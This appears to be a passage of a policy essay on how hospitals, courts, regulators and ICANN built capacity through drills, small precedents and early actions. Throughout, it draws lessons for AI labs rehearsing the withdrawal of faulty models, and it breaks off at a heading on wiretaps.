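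On the night of the Manchester Arena bombing, a year after the Winchester Accord exercise, the police duty officer had too much to do. Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing* reported the inquiry's finding that the force had known of this risk and had not taken adequate steps. In its statement on the findings, Greater Manchester Police (2022) admitted that it had failed to act on the lessons of earlier exercises.

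The hospitals and the police had both found a weakness before the bombing, so their results differed because of what they did next. The police problem was probably also harder to fix. Hospital staff could change how they ordered blood within weeks, whereas the police eventually rebuilt their whole control room operation, with more staff and a single site. An exercise can easily reveal a weakness that no one attending has the money or authority to fix.

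### What the drill teaches people to do

When a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, the coastal city of Kamaishi had almost 3,000 pupils of primary and junior high school age. Five died, all of them away from school at the time. Many accounts, including the World Bank's *Learning from Megadisasters* (2014), credit the city's disaster education for the high survival rate.

Toshitaka Katada, an engineer, had worked with Kamaishi's schools for several years. He taught children to distrust the official hazard maps, run without waiting for others and keep going as long as they could. After the earthquake, pupils at Kamaishi East Junior High School ran to an agreed meeting place on higher ground, and children from the primary school next door followed. When the meeting place looked unsafe, they all climbed higher. The tsunami submerged both schools, which were outside the danger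 zone on the maps.

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, 74 of 108 pupils and ten members of staff died in the 2011 tsunami. Richard Lloyd Parry describes in *Ghosts of the Tsunami* (2017) how the children waited in the playground for most of an hour while adults discussed where to go, although there was a hill close by. The school's emergency manual told staff to take the children to a vacant lot or park but didn't name one, so the school had no specific route to rehearse. In 2018 the Sendai High Court held the local authorities liable, partly because they had left the manual without a named evacuation site.

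The contrast between Kamaishi and Okawa gives only limited support to Katada's training, because almost every other school on the coast also kept its pupils alive, and most had never worked with him. By Parry's count, 75 children died in the tsunami while in the care of their teachers, and 74 of them were at Okawa. Okawa is therefore the case that needs explaining, and its failure is better evidence for the value of a settled plan than Kamaishi's success is for the value of an unusual programme of drills.

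Kamaishi also had a drill that did harm. In the Unosumai district, where the children escaped, residents had practised evacuating to a new disaster prevention centre, most recently earlier that month. The centre was conveniently close, but the city had never designated it as a tsunami refuge. More than 100 people fled there, as they had practised, and died.

The residents had learned to go to a particular building, while the children had learned to go higher, and only going higher still worked when the wave was larger than expected. An AI lab could make the residents' mistake if it always practises withdrawing a model by moving users to an older one. Its staff may then do this even when the older model has the same fault.

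### Weaknesses that nobody repaired

In July 2004, about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans, drove a million people from their homes and killed more than 60,000. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city. A US Senate committee found in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that officials had never finished the plans they began during the exercise, and that the federal emergency agency had put off some follow-up work for lack of money. The unfinished plans included transport for people without cars.

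The evacuation was one part of the response to Katrina that had improved. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans before turning away, and people leaving the city sat in traffic for hours. Louisiana then redesigned its plan for opening both sides of the motorways to outbound cars. More than a million people left the region before Katrina, and traffic moved far better. Ivan worked like an unplanned practice decision, because it showed the state where the roads jammed a year before a much graver evacuation. The delays also annoyed hundreds of thousands of voters, which may have done more to make the state fix the plan urgently than anything in the Pam documents.

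The UK had more time to act on Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in October 2016. Officials concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, reported evidence that central government had kept the lessons from local councils, which provide much of the country's social care. By 2019 the follow-up programme was two years late, and preparations for a no-deal Brexit delayed it further, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*.

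When COVID-19 arrived, Scotland had yet to complete eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The unfinished ones included checking that protective equipment fitted staff and expanding social care, The Herald reported in *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) has a section headed "A lack of action".

Cygnus simulated influenza, which spreads differently from COVID-19, and carrying out every recommendation would not have given the country a testing and tracing system on the scale it needed. It is fair to criticise the choice of disease, but masks that fit and spare places in social care would have been useful against either one. The government had also held a smaller exercise, Alice, in 2016, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus.

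Crimson Contagion, an American exercise, is a weaker example of neglect. Between January and August 2019, the US health department and a dozen states rehearsed their response to an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that the exercise had exposed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and doubts about the supply of medical equipment. Officials wrote the draft report in October 2019, about three months before the first American case of Covid-19, which was too little time to rebuild a medical supply industry.

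These cases could give too bleak a picture, because nobody holds an inquiry when an organisation fixes a weakness and then copes well. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022), in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, avoided this problem by starting with the exercises. Of 22 published reports on mass-casualty exercises, 13 described changes that the organisers had made or intended to make, and nine described none.

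Even 13 out of 22 may be too high, since it includes promises, and some of the reports didn't specify the changes. On the other hand, some organisations may have fixed problems without writing about them. Ledbury and colleagues suspect that running an exercise takes so much work that people come to treat it as the goal. They also found that the lessons from exercises overlap with those from real disasters, which suggests that exercises find the right problems, and that those problems often remain when a disaster comes.

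A rehearsal can miss problems if staff skip steps. In an example from their review, staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard don't discover that nobody knows where it is.

The COVID-19 inquiry tried to make such neglect harder by recommending that the four governments of the UK hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each government should publish its findings within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

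In the first test of the new approach, Exercise Pegasus, thousands of people responded to a simulated outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island on three days in September and October 2025, according to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Early findings went into the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. National Health Executive, a trade publication, lists measures in the new strategy such as larger stocks of laboratory chemicals and common standards for data.

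Ministers used the findings of Pegasus in a public strategy within months, a clear improvement on Cygnus. They have been slower to publish the findings themselves, which councils and hospitals cannot use until they receive them. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter, more than a year after the third exercise day (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government could reply that the deadline for publishing runs from the end of the last phase, but it could then postpone the deadline by prolonging the exercise.

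### Breaking live systems on purpose

Some software companies test themselves with real failures as well as simulated ones. Since 2006, Google has run a programme called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), in which staff deliberately cause failures in the company's own systems and working procedures. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, explained in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) that the aim was to find weaknesses and fix them before an uncontrolled failure exposed them. The tests also cover people, for instance by making headquarters unreachable so that staff elsewhere have to take over.

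Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers. It runs during office hours, when engineers are available to respond. Because any server might shut down on any working day, engineers have to design services that keep running without it. Netflix later built a larger version that simulates losing an entire region of its cloud provider's data centres.

Unlike hospitals, these companies have frequent real failures to compare with their practice. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rents out because of a security flaw. Netflix reported that the restart affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 did not come back, but that customers noticed no interruption. A year later, Netflix moved its traffic away from a region where Amazon's services were failing and had only brief trouble. This evidence comes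 from Netflix's own engineers, and there is no comparison with a similar company that did not use Chaos Monkey. But it covers real events, as only one of the 20 studies in the review by Pek and colleagues did.

These tests are closer to practice decisions than to drills because they shut down real servers. An AI lab could use the same method by switching off a model for a small share of its users, without warning the staff who would have to respond, and measuring how long the staff took to move those users elsewhere.

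Testing like Netflix's is less promising for decisions that divide people. Everyone at Netflix wants the service to survive a broken server, so a test shows only whether they know how to keep it running. It would not show whether a head of sales would give up real revenue. Server failures also happen thousands of times in much the same way, while a lab may have to withdraw a leading model only once.

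### Plans that reassure

In *Mission Improbable: Using Fantasy Documents to Tame Disaster* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but could not work. They cover disasters that the planners know very little about, and their main use is to persuade the public, regulators or the planners' own colleagues that experts have the danger under control. The planners often believe in the plans themselves, which makes the plans more persuasive.

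Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up large oil spills, evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear power station, and recovering from nuclear war. The oil industry had an approved plan for a major spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, but when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

He also explains that planners make such a plan believable by comparing the disaster with something people have handled before. They treat a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one, and an evacuation from radiation as a busy rush hour. These comparisons hide important differences. For example, bus drivers might not be willing to drive towards a damaged reactor while their own families were trying to leave.

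Practice decisions carry the same serious risk. A lab that has withdrawn a model with twenty thousand users could claim in its next safety plan that it has proved it can withdraw any model. This claim would have the same form as the oil companies' claim about spills, and it would be more convincing than an untested plan because it would be partly true.

A drill can mislead, because its best-supported effect is that people feel better prepared, whether or not they are. A drill is more reassuring if the organisers can point to something they changed afterwards, such as a contract, a budget or the number of people in a control room, and if an outsider can check the change.

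### AI exercises so far

Organisers have publicly described few AI crisis exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It held a second in September, on an incident in the financial sector. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on both exercises. The playbook explains what companies should report when someone attacks an AI system and how CISA will pass the information on.

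CISA's playbook is the clearest case of a change that came from an AI exercise, though CISA had already planned to write it when it held the first exercise. The exercises probably affected the playbook's contents more than the decision to write it. The playbook is also voluntary, so a company can still choose to say nothing.

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 security leaders and experts from government, industry and research ranked possible projects. They ranked frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents third for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance.

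*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games. Players often raced one another and struggled to cooperate once a race had begun. Games like this can show officials pressures they hadn't considered, but players don't practise any procedure that they could use at work the next day. The designers also choose the rules, so a game in which races end badly partly reflects what they already believed.

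RAND, an American research institute, developed an exercise format called "The Day After" in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises, and has recently applied it to advanced AI. Participants first act as senior officials just after a disaster, then return to the present and discuss what they should do now to prepare for it. In one AI scenario, destructive cyberattacks strike the United States, and participants have to work out whether a hostile state or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. Returning to the present is sensible because it turns the discussion into a list of preparations, though someone still has to carry them out.

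AI companies run their own exercises. In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs had been preparing privately for a major AI disaster. They had worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, communications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The exercises Axios described focused on the political fallout and how to brief Congress.

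Companies need to prepare to brief officials, who will want answers within hours. But rehearsing a briefing to Congress doesn't show whether engineers can take a model offline in a day. If the labs have also rehearsed this, they have not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the exercises were thorough or merely reassuring.

| Exercise | Published results | Publicly reported change |
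|---|---|---|
| CISA tabletop exercises, 2024 | Yes, through the playbook | A voluntary playbook for sharing information, January 2025 |
| *Intelligence Rising*, 2020–2024 | Yes, lessons from 43 games | None |
| RAND's "Day After" exercises on AI | Yes | None |
| RAND Europe's exercises with the UK and Canadian institutes | Yes | None |
| AI companies' private exercises, reported in 2026 | No | None |

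The exercises with empty entries in the last column may still have been useful. An official who played a Cabinet member in the RAND Europe sessions may have later rewritten a plan that the public will never see. But Cygnus also had a thorough report, and if its organisers had published it with a list of who was to do what by when, councils could have asked why the work was late.

Exercises between countries are rarer still. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based international organisation World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern advanced AI. About 40% had fairly stable arrangements for responding to incidents, recovering from them and reviewing what happened. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had such arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Arrangements for taking part in international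 bodies and sharing standards were more common, with more than half of the countries having them.

China has put more of its preparations into written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines from September 2025 set out how providers of generative AI should prepare for, detect, respond to and recover from incidents. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the country's mechanisms for preparing in advance are underdeveloped.

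The World Internet Conference's assessment relies on public information about laws, institutions and other arrangements. It can therefore miss secret rehearsals, and it may credit a country for an impressive procedure it has never tried.

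## How have courts built authority through small cases?

A court's ruling in even a trivial dispute may bind judges in later cases, whereas a drill produces no decision that anyone has to follow. Courts have therefore been making something like practice decisions for centuries, and some first claimed major powers of their own in cases about a minor official post, a customs charge or an unpaid bill.

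### How a precedent binds

Suppose a court rules that a hotel must compensate a guest whose suitcase was stolen from a locked room. A judge follows that precedent by ordering the hotel to compensate the next guest who loses a suitcase the same way. If the next guest had left the door open, the judge may distinguish the precedent, which means finding a relevant difference that justifies another result. A court with enough authority, usually the highest one, may instead overrule the precedent by declaring that it was wrong and that judges should stop following it.

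Precedent matters most when a judge disagrees with the earlier decision. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, explains that judges must follow a binding decision even if they think it mistaken. Edmundson (2008), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, adds that the earlier decision counts as a reason however weak its reasoning was. By this standard, a lab follows precedent if it would rather keep a second model online but withdraws it because it withdrew the first, not if it withdraws the second because withdrawal is again the best choice.

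Schauer argued in "Precedent", a 1987 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, that a judge who knows others will rely on today's decision has to consider what it will commit them to. She may reject the result that seems best today because it would do harm as a general practice. She also has to guess how later judges will describe her decision, since no two cases are identical. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer calls the advice to treat like cases alike largely useless until someone says what makes them alike. An AI lab's withdrawal of a minor model could later count as a precedent for withdrawing any dangerous model, or only for withdrawing models that earn little money. If the lab wants the precedent to apply broadly, it should say so when it withdraws the model.

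### A claim of power with nothing to defy

In March 1801, at the end of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in Washington. John Marshall, then both secretary of state and chief justice, failed to have the signed commission delivered. The new president, Thomas Jefferson, withheld it. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, the new secretary of state, to hand it over.

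*Marbury v. Madison* (1803) concerned a minor post, but the Court was in a weak position. Jefferson's party had cancelled its sittings for 1802, and Madison would probably have ignored an order. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to his commission but that the Court could not help him, because the section of a 1789 statute that let him bring his case directly to the Supreme Court was unconstitutional and therefore void. As Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* explains, the Court had asserted a power to review statutes while avoiding a direct confrontation with Jefferson. In a much more important case six days later, the Court upheld the law by which Jefferson's party had abolished sixteen federal judgeships.

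Historians disagree about how much of this Marshall planned. He could have stopped at the jurisdiction problem, but he spent most of his opinion on Marbury's rights, which suggests that he wanted to make a point. However, according to a review from the Independent Institute, the historian Charles Hobson calls the ruling a "strategic retreat" and says that few people still disputed the courts' power to void statutes. Klarman (2001), in *How Great Were the "Great" Marshall Court Decisions?*, also questions the importance scholars give to Marshall's famous cases.

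The Supreme Court's other cases are the best evidence that it did not build its authority through *Marbury v. Madison* alone. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes *Marbury* as the first case in which the Court invalidated an Act of Congress. In *Judicial Review of Congress Before the Civil War*, Whittington (2009) found 62 cases between 1789 and 1861 in which the Court ruled on whether a federal statute was constitutional. It struck down or limited the statute in about 20 of them (32%). The traditional story that the Court did not use this power against Congress again until *Dred Scott v. Sandford* in 1857 is therefore wrong.

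One of these cases came nine years before *Marbury*. A 1792 statute required judges to investigate pension claims from injured veterans and submit their findings to the secretary of war, and the judges objected that this was not judicial work. In 1794 the government and a veteran named Yale Todd brought a friendly lawsuit, and the Court held that pensions granted this way were invalid. Congress had already replaced the statute, so the ruling upset hardly anyone. Most of the cases were similarly minor, and Whittington concludes that the Court "established the power of judicial review by using it".

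Before the states ratified the Constitution, an opponent writing as Brutus predicted this process. He warned that in obscure lawsuits "one adjudication will form a precedent to the next", and that judges would probably make a series of such decisions before the public heard about them. He distrusted this process because the people would have no chance to object while objecting was easy. A lab that used cases nobody noticed to establish its authority to withdraw models would deserve the same criticism.

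The Court also rarely had reason to obstruct the government. Jefferson's party mainly wanted to shrink the federal government, so it had little to fear from judges, as Law & Liberty's *What Did John Marshall Accomplish in Marbury v. Madison?* points out. The serious test came with *Dred Scott*, when the Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. By then, according to Whittington, leaders of both established parties wanted the Court to settle the question. But Abraham Lincoln's Republicans refused to treat it as settled, and in 1862 Congress banned slavery in the territories anyway. Decades of small cases had made it normal to ask the Court such questions, but they had not persuaded the losing side to accept its answer to the most serious one.

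### A customs charge and an electricity bill

The European Court of Justice had even less to rely on when it began its most important work. It served the European Economic Community, which six countries had founded by treaty in 1957, and it had no one to enforce its judgments. Treaties normally bind governments, and each country decides for itself how to resolve conflicts between a treaty and its own statutes.

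In 1960 a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, imported a chemical used in glue from West Germany. Dutch customs charged 8% duty instead of 3%, although the European Economic Community's founding treaty prohibited new increases. The company complained to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the European Court whether a private company could rely on the treaty. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments and the Court's own legal adviser argued against the company. In 1963 the judges ruled that individuals could enforce some treaty provisions in national courts, a doctrine called direct effect. They left the Dutch tribunal to apply the ruling to the customs charge.

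A year later the Court went further, in a case about an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, or about three dollars. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in an electricity company, refused to pay the bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the industry. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court held that Community law prevails over national statutes, including later ones. The Italian government lost on this principle but did not have to give up its new company, because the nationalisation survived.

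People outside the Court did much of the planning. Morten Rasmussen's 2014 history of *Van Gend en Loos* describes how the European Commission's lawyers pressed for direct effect and how Dutch lawyers looked for suitable cases. Amedeo Arena's 2019 article on *Costa* shows that Costa's lawyer, Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, deliberately turned the electricity bill into a constitutional dispute. The Netherlands was also a good place to start because its constitution already let some treaties override statutes.

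According to Trevor Hartley's textbook on European Community law, the European Court of Justice generally introduces a doctrine with qualifications, sometimes in a case where it doesn't affect the outcome. If few people protest, the judges repeat the doctrine in later cases and gradually remove the qualifications. Opponents have little reason to fight it at the start, and by the time it hurts them, other people have relied on it for years.

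National judges were slow to accept the supremacy of Community law. Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled against it only months before *Costa*, and did not let ordinary judges set aside conflicting Italian statutes until 1984. France's highest administrative court did not accept it until 1989. In 1974 the German Constitutional Court claimed the right to refuse Community law that violated basic rights. It largely stopped using that power in 1986, once it was satisfied that the European Court protected basic rights.

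Governments could still resist when enough was at stake. In 1979, after sixteen years of precedents, the European Court ruled that French restrictions on British lamb were illegal. France refused to lift them until the following year, when ministers agreed on a common policy for the lamb market that protected French farmers.

### Law schools before primary schools

In the United States, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) used small cases to try to overturn a precedent. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court had allowed states to separate people by race if the facilities were equal. Southern states used the ruling to justify separate schools for millions of children, though the schools were rarely equal.

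Charles Hamilton Houston, who led the NAACP's legal campaign from 1935, began with law schools and other graduate schools. These schools had few students, all adults, so white voters were less likely to panic. Most southern states had no law school for black students, and every judge knew what a good law school was like.

Each case took away one way for states to avoid integration. In *Murray* (1936), Maryland's highest court upheld an order admitting Donald Murray to the state's only public law school. Missouri offered to pay for Lloyd Gaines to study in another state, and in 1938 the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Texas opened a separate law school after Heman Sweatt applied to the white one. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Court held that the new school was unequal partly because it lacked the old one's reputation and influential graduates. Oklahoma admitted George McLaurin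 to its university but made him sit apart in classrooms, the library and the cafeteria. The Court ruled for him on the same day as Sweatt. Since he had the same teachers and books as everyone else, the Court was objecting to the separation itself.

The Court went much further in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), unanimously ruling that separate public schools were unconstitutional. Mark Tushnet's 1987 history of the campaign describes lawyers who often had to improvise because money and willing plaintiffs were scarce, although in hindsight their cases look like a steady progression. Gaines disappeared in 1939, before his lawyers could challenge the separate law school that Missouri had hurriedly set up, and the campaign did not win a comparable victory for years.

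Universities had mostly obeyed the early rulings, but *Brown* met organised resistance. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used soldiers to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent federal troops to escort them in. When the school board asked to delay integration, the Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) and quoted *Marbury* to support its authority.

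Whittington and Rinderle (2012), in *Making a Mountain Out of a Molehill?*, trace much of *Marbury*'s modern fame to this period. They report Robert Clinton's earlier finding that the Supreme Court cited *Marbury* in support of judicial review only about ten times before *Cooper*, and then fifty times in the next quarter century. Their own wider search found more attention to *Marbury* in the nineteenth century than Clinton had claimed, but they agree that judges later gave it a new importance. Institutions can therefore choose a founding precedent in hindsight, when they need one, so it is risky to conclude from *Marbury* that anyone can pick a small case in advance and expect it to become a major precedent.

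The precedents did not desegregate many schools by themselves. Gerald Rosenberg calculated in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that in 1964, ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of black children in the South attended school with white children. By 1973 the figure was about 91%. Between those years, Congress threatened to withhold federal money from segregated schools and the courts began to demand results. The small cases had won the legal argument, but most schools desegregated after officials attached a penalty to disobedience.

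### The court that confronted a president

Russia created a Constitutional Court with wide powers in 1991, though the country had no history of independent courts. Epstein, Shvetsova and Knight (2001), in *The Role of Constitutional Courts*, explain the court's troubles with what they call tolerance intervals. A president or parliament has a preferred policy and will put up with rulings within some range of it rather than fight them. The range is wider when the case matters less to them, when judges can rule clearly and with little dissent, when the public likes the result and when the public trusts the court. Judges who stay within everyone's range gain standing, which widens the range for later cases.

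In 1992 and 1993 the Russian Constitutional Court took on major political disputes instead of building authority through small cases. Of its 29 decisions, 18 concerned the division of power between president and parliament or between Moscow and the regions. Epstein and colleagues found that no ruling in these areas would have been tolerated by all sides. The court's first decision struck down one of President Boris Yeltsin's decrees, and he complied after some persuasion. The region of Tatarstan then ignored a ruling against its referendum. When Yeltsin dissolved parliament in September 1993, the court declared within hours that he had given grounds for his removal, and he suspended the court on 7 October.

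Russia's Constitutional Court resumed work in 1995 under a new law that narrowed some of its powers. Over the next two years, 24 of its 34 decisions concerned individual rights and only four concerned the division of power between president and parliament. In 1998 President Yeltsin said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked because the court had decided the matter.

Epstein and colleagues count disputes with the regions as unsafe in the first period and safe in the second, because politicians had become more tolerant of such rulings. If these disputes are counted as unsafe in both periods, the share of unsafe cases still fell sharply, from 62% to 29%. But the greater tolerance came mainly from a new constitution, which was not a result of the judges' careful choice of cases. Surveys in the late 1990s also found little change in public trust since January 1993, when only 10% of Russians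 said they generally trusted the court, which weakens the idea that safe decisions build public confidence. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they need data on the petitions the court turned down.

A court can survive by avoiding fights, but it may never become willing to decide a serious case against those in power. Russia's Constitutional Court approved the treaty annexing Crimea in 2014, a day after it was signed, and in 2020 it approved constitutional changes that let Vladimir Putin run for president again. A lab that only withdraws models its investors don't care about could end up similarly unwilling to withdraw one that matters to them.

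### From a curfew to the camps

A small precedent can also work as intended and do great harm. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a wartime curfew on Japanese Americans and said it was deciding only the curfew question. Eighteen months later, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), it relied on that case to uphold the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government sent about 120,000 people to camps.

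Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the Court was treating the curfew case as if it had settled the questions it left open. He argued that a military order would end with the emergency, but a ruling that justified it would remain. Its principle, he wrote, "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. He did not think judges could have stopped the army in wartime, but he would have refused to declare its order constitutional.

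The Supreme Court did not clearly repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018, 73 years after the war ended. By then, a lower court had overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction and Congress had apologised and paid compensation. Jackson's approach suggests a safeguard for labs and governments. When they take an emergency measure they do not want treated as a precedent, they can say so explicitly, though the curfew case shows that even an explicit limit may not hold.

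### Mistaking one case for the typical case

Lawyers often say that hard cases make bad law. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), suspects that ordinary cases do too. Judges who announce a rule are deciding many future cases, so they need to imagine what those cases will be like. But they have only one case in front of them, and they tend to assume it is typical.

Schauer bases this on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, people who buy insurance a week after a hurricane overestimate the chance of another. Court cases may be particularly misleading examples, since people go to court only over disputes they think are worth fighting.

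Sherwin replied in *Judges as Rulemakers* that Schauer is persuasive about these risks but may be too harsh on judge-made law as a whole. Writing rules in advance may not avoid the risks either. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that legislators and regulators often act after a notorious event that was just as untypical as the cases courts decide.

Practice decisions are more exposed to this problem than lawsuits because institutions choose them to be manageable. If the lab in the invented case turns its one-day withdrawal into a rule for every faulty model, it assumes that all users can switch as easily as the minor model's did. A hospital that has built the main model into its emergency department might need a week, and cutting it off sooner could hurt patients. The lab would learn more from several withdrawals with different kinds of users, faults and time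 limits, and should keep its rule narrow until it has tried them.

### What judges have and labs lack

Judges in higher courts generally have to explain their decisions. Schauer notes that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives a reason makes a commitment about other cases. If a lab says it withdrew a model because the model helped people attack hospitals, customers can ask why another model that does the same is still online. If the lab says only that it acted "out of caution", they have no specific reason to hold it to. Labs have no general duty to give the more specific explanation.

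Courts also get a steady supply of disputes brought by other people. The early Supreme Court ruled on federal statutes less than once a year on average, but it heard many other cases, and Hobson attributes its rise to this ordinary work. The Russian court received about 30,000 petitions before its suspension, so it had many safer cases to choose from. A frontier lab may have only a handful of occasions to withdraw a model before a high-stakes one, and it decides for itself which occasions count.

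Someone who loses in a lower court can usually appeal to judges who had no part in the decision. A lab's customer can complain to the lab, or sue if it broke a contract, but no independent body can rule that the lab misread its own precedent. The lab can also abandon a precedent far more easily than a court can. The Supreme Court needed a majority of its justices and a published opinion to repudiate *Korematsu*, whereas a new chief executive could drop a lab's practice of withdrawing faulty models without announcing it.

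## What have standards bodies, regulators and scientists achieved by acting early?

Standards bodies, regulators and groups of scientists can often choose when to make a small decision, whereas a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. Some have made small decisions years before a harder one. The example that comes closest to pure practice concerns a cryptographic key.

### Changing a key that nobody had stolen

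The domain name system (DNS) finds the numerical address of the computer behind a web or email address. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers detect forged answers. All these signatures depend on one master key, which belongs to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Network operators around the world run resolvers, which look up addresses for users. Each resolver that checks signatures keeps its own record of which master key to trust. If ICANN switches to a new key and a resolver trusts only the old one, its users can't reach websites or send email until someone fixes the resolver.

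Anyone who stole the private half of the key could forge answers, so ICANN would have to replace it quickly. In 2013 ICANN's security committee, SSAC, reported general agreement that the key would have to change eventually, but no agreement on how often to schedule a change. ICANN decided to change the key without waiting for a theft. Slides on the plan from ENOG, a forum for network operators, list "operational preparedness" as the primary reason. The key had no expiry date and no known weakness, and the planners preferred to "exercise process in normal conditions". They also thought that no test environment could cover every possibility, which is a good reason to choose a real change over a drill.

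Planning began in December 2014, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover*, and the change was due on 11 October 2017. In the months before, some resolvers began to signal which keys they trusted. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that these signals came from a small group and often contradicted one another, but that some resolvers seemed to lack the new key. ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers who had forgotten to add the key to their programs, and operators who were not yet using it.

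The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. According to APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018), ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change might have caused. ICANN called the result "an overwhelming success". Müller, Thomas and colleagues set out to examine that verdict independently in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*.

The key change unexpectedly increased requests for the list of keys. The root servers of Verisign, a company that helps run the top level of the DNS, received about 15 million of these requests a day before the change and 75 million afterwards. In January 2019 ICANN marked the old key as revoked, and by March the figure had reached 1.15 billion (Verisign, 2019). The engineers had expected the revocation to have no noticeable effect. The servers handled the load, but no drill would have revealed the increase, because the requests came from other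 people's machines.

ICANN first changed the root key in 2018 and meant to repeat the change every three years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies at which staff and outside witnesses handle the key. ICANN made a replacement key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the hardware that protected it. The second change came on 11 October 2026, exactly eight years after the first, so the skill that ICANN gained in 2018 had time to fade. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) argues that operators should change keys regularly to stay in practice.

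Nobody could say with confidence how many users were ready for the new key. Wessels and Arends found that more than 95% of the resolvers that send signals trusted it. APNIC tried to measure users rather than resolvers, and its test in April 2026 suggested that slightly fewer than half of the users it could classify were behind resolvers that trusted the key. APNIC considered this result improbable and attributed it to the test method.

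The switch to the new root zone key went well. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relayed ICANN's announcement that it had completed the switch on schedule and was investigating reports of problems on some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported only isolated faults, including older mail servers that had stopped delivering messages and a home router whose software had only the old key.

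It is unclear whether ICANN could now replace a stolen key. It published the latest key in the DNS 21 months before using it. Resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key, and they trust it only because the old key has signed it. After a theft, ICANN would not have 21 months, and the old key's signature would not prove that a new key was genuine. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) from PTI, the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, covers both theft and loss, but nobody has had to carry it out. ICANN has practised the work inside its own secure rooms and learned how to reach operators, but the hardest part of an emergency response is still only planned.

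The next change will be more demanding because ICANN also intends to replace the signing method. Some commenters objected that the plan had no criteria for deciding when to adjust the schedule, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). ICANN had to make that decision in 2017.

### Refusing to build in wiretaps

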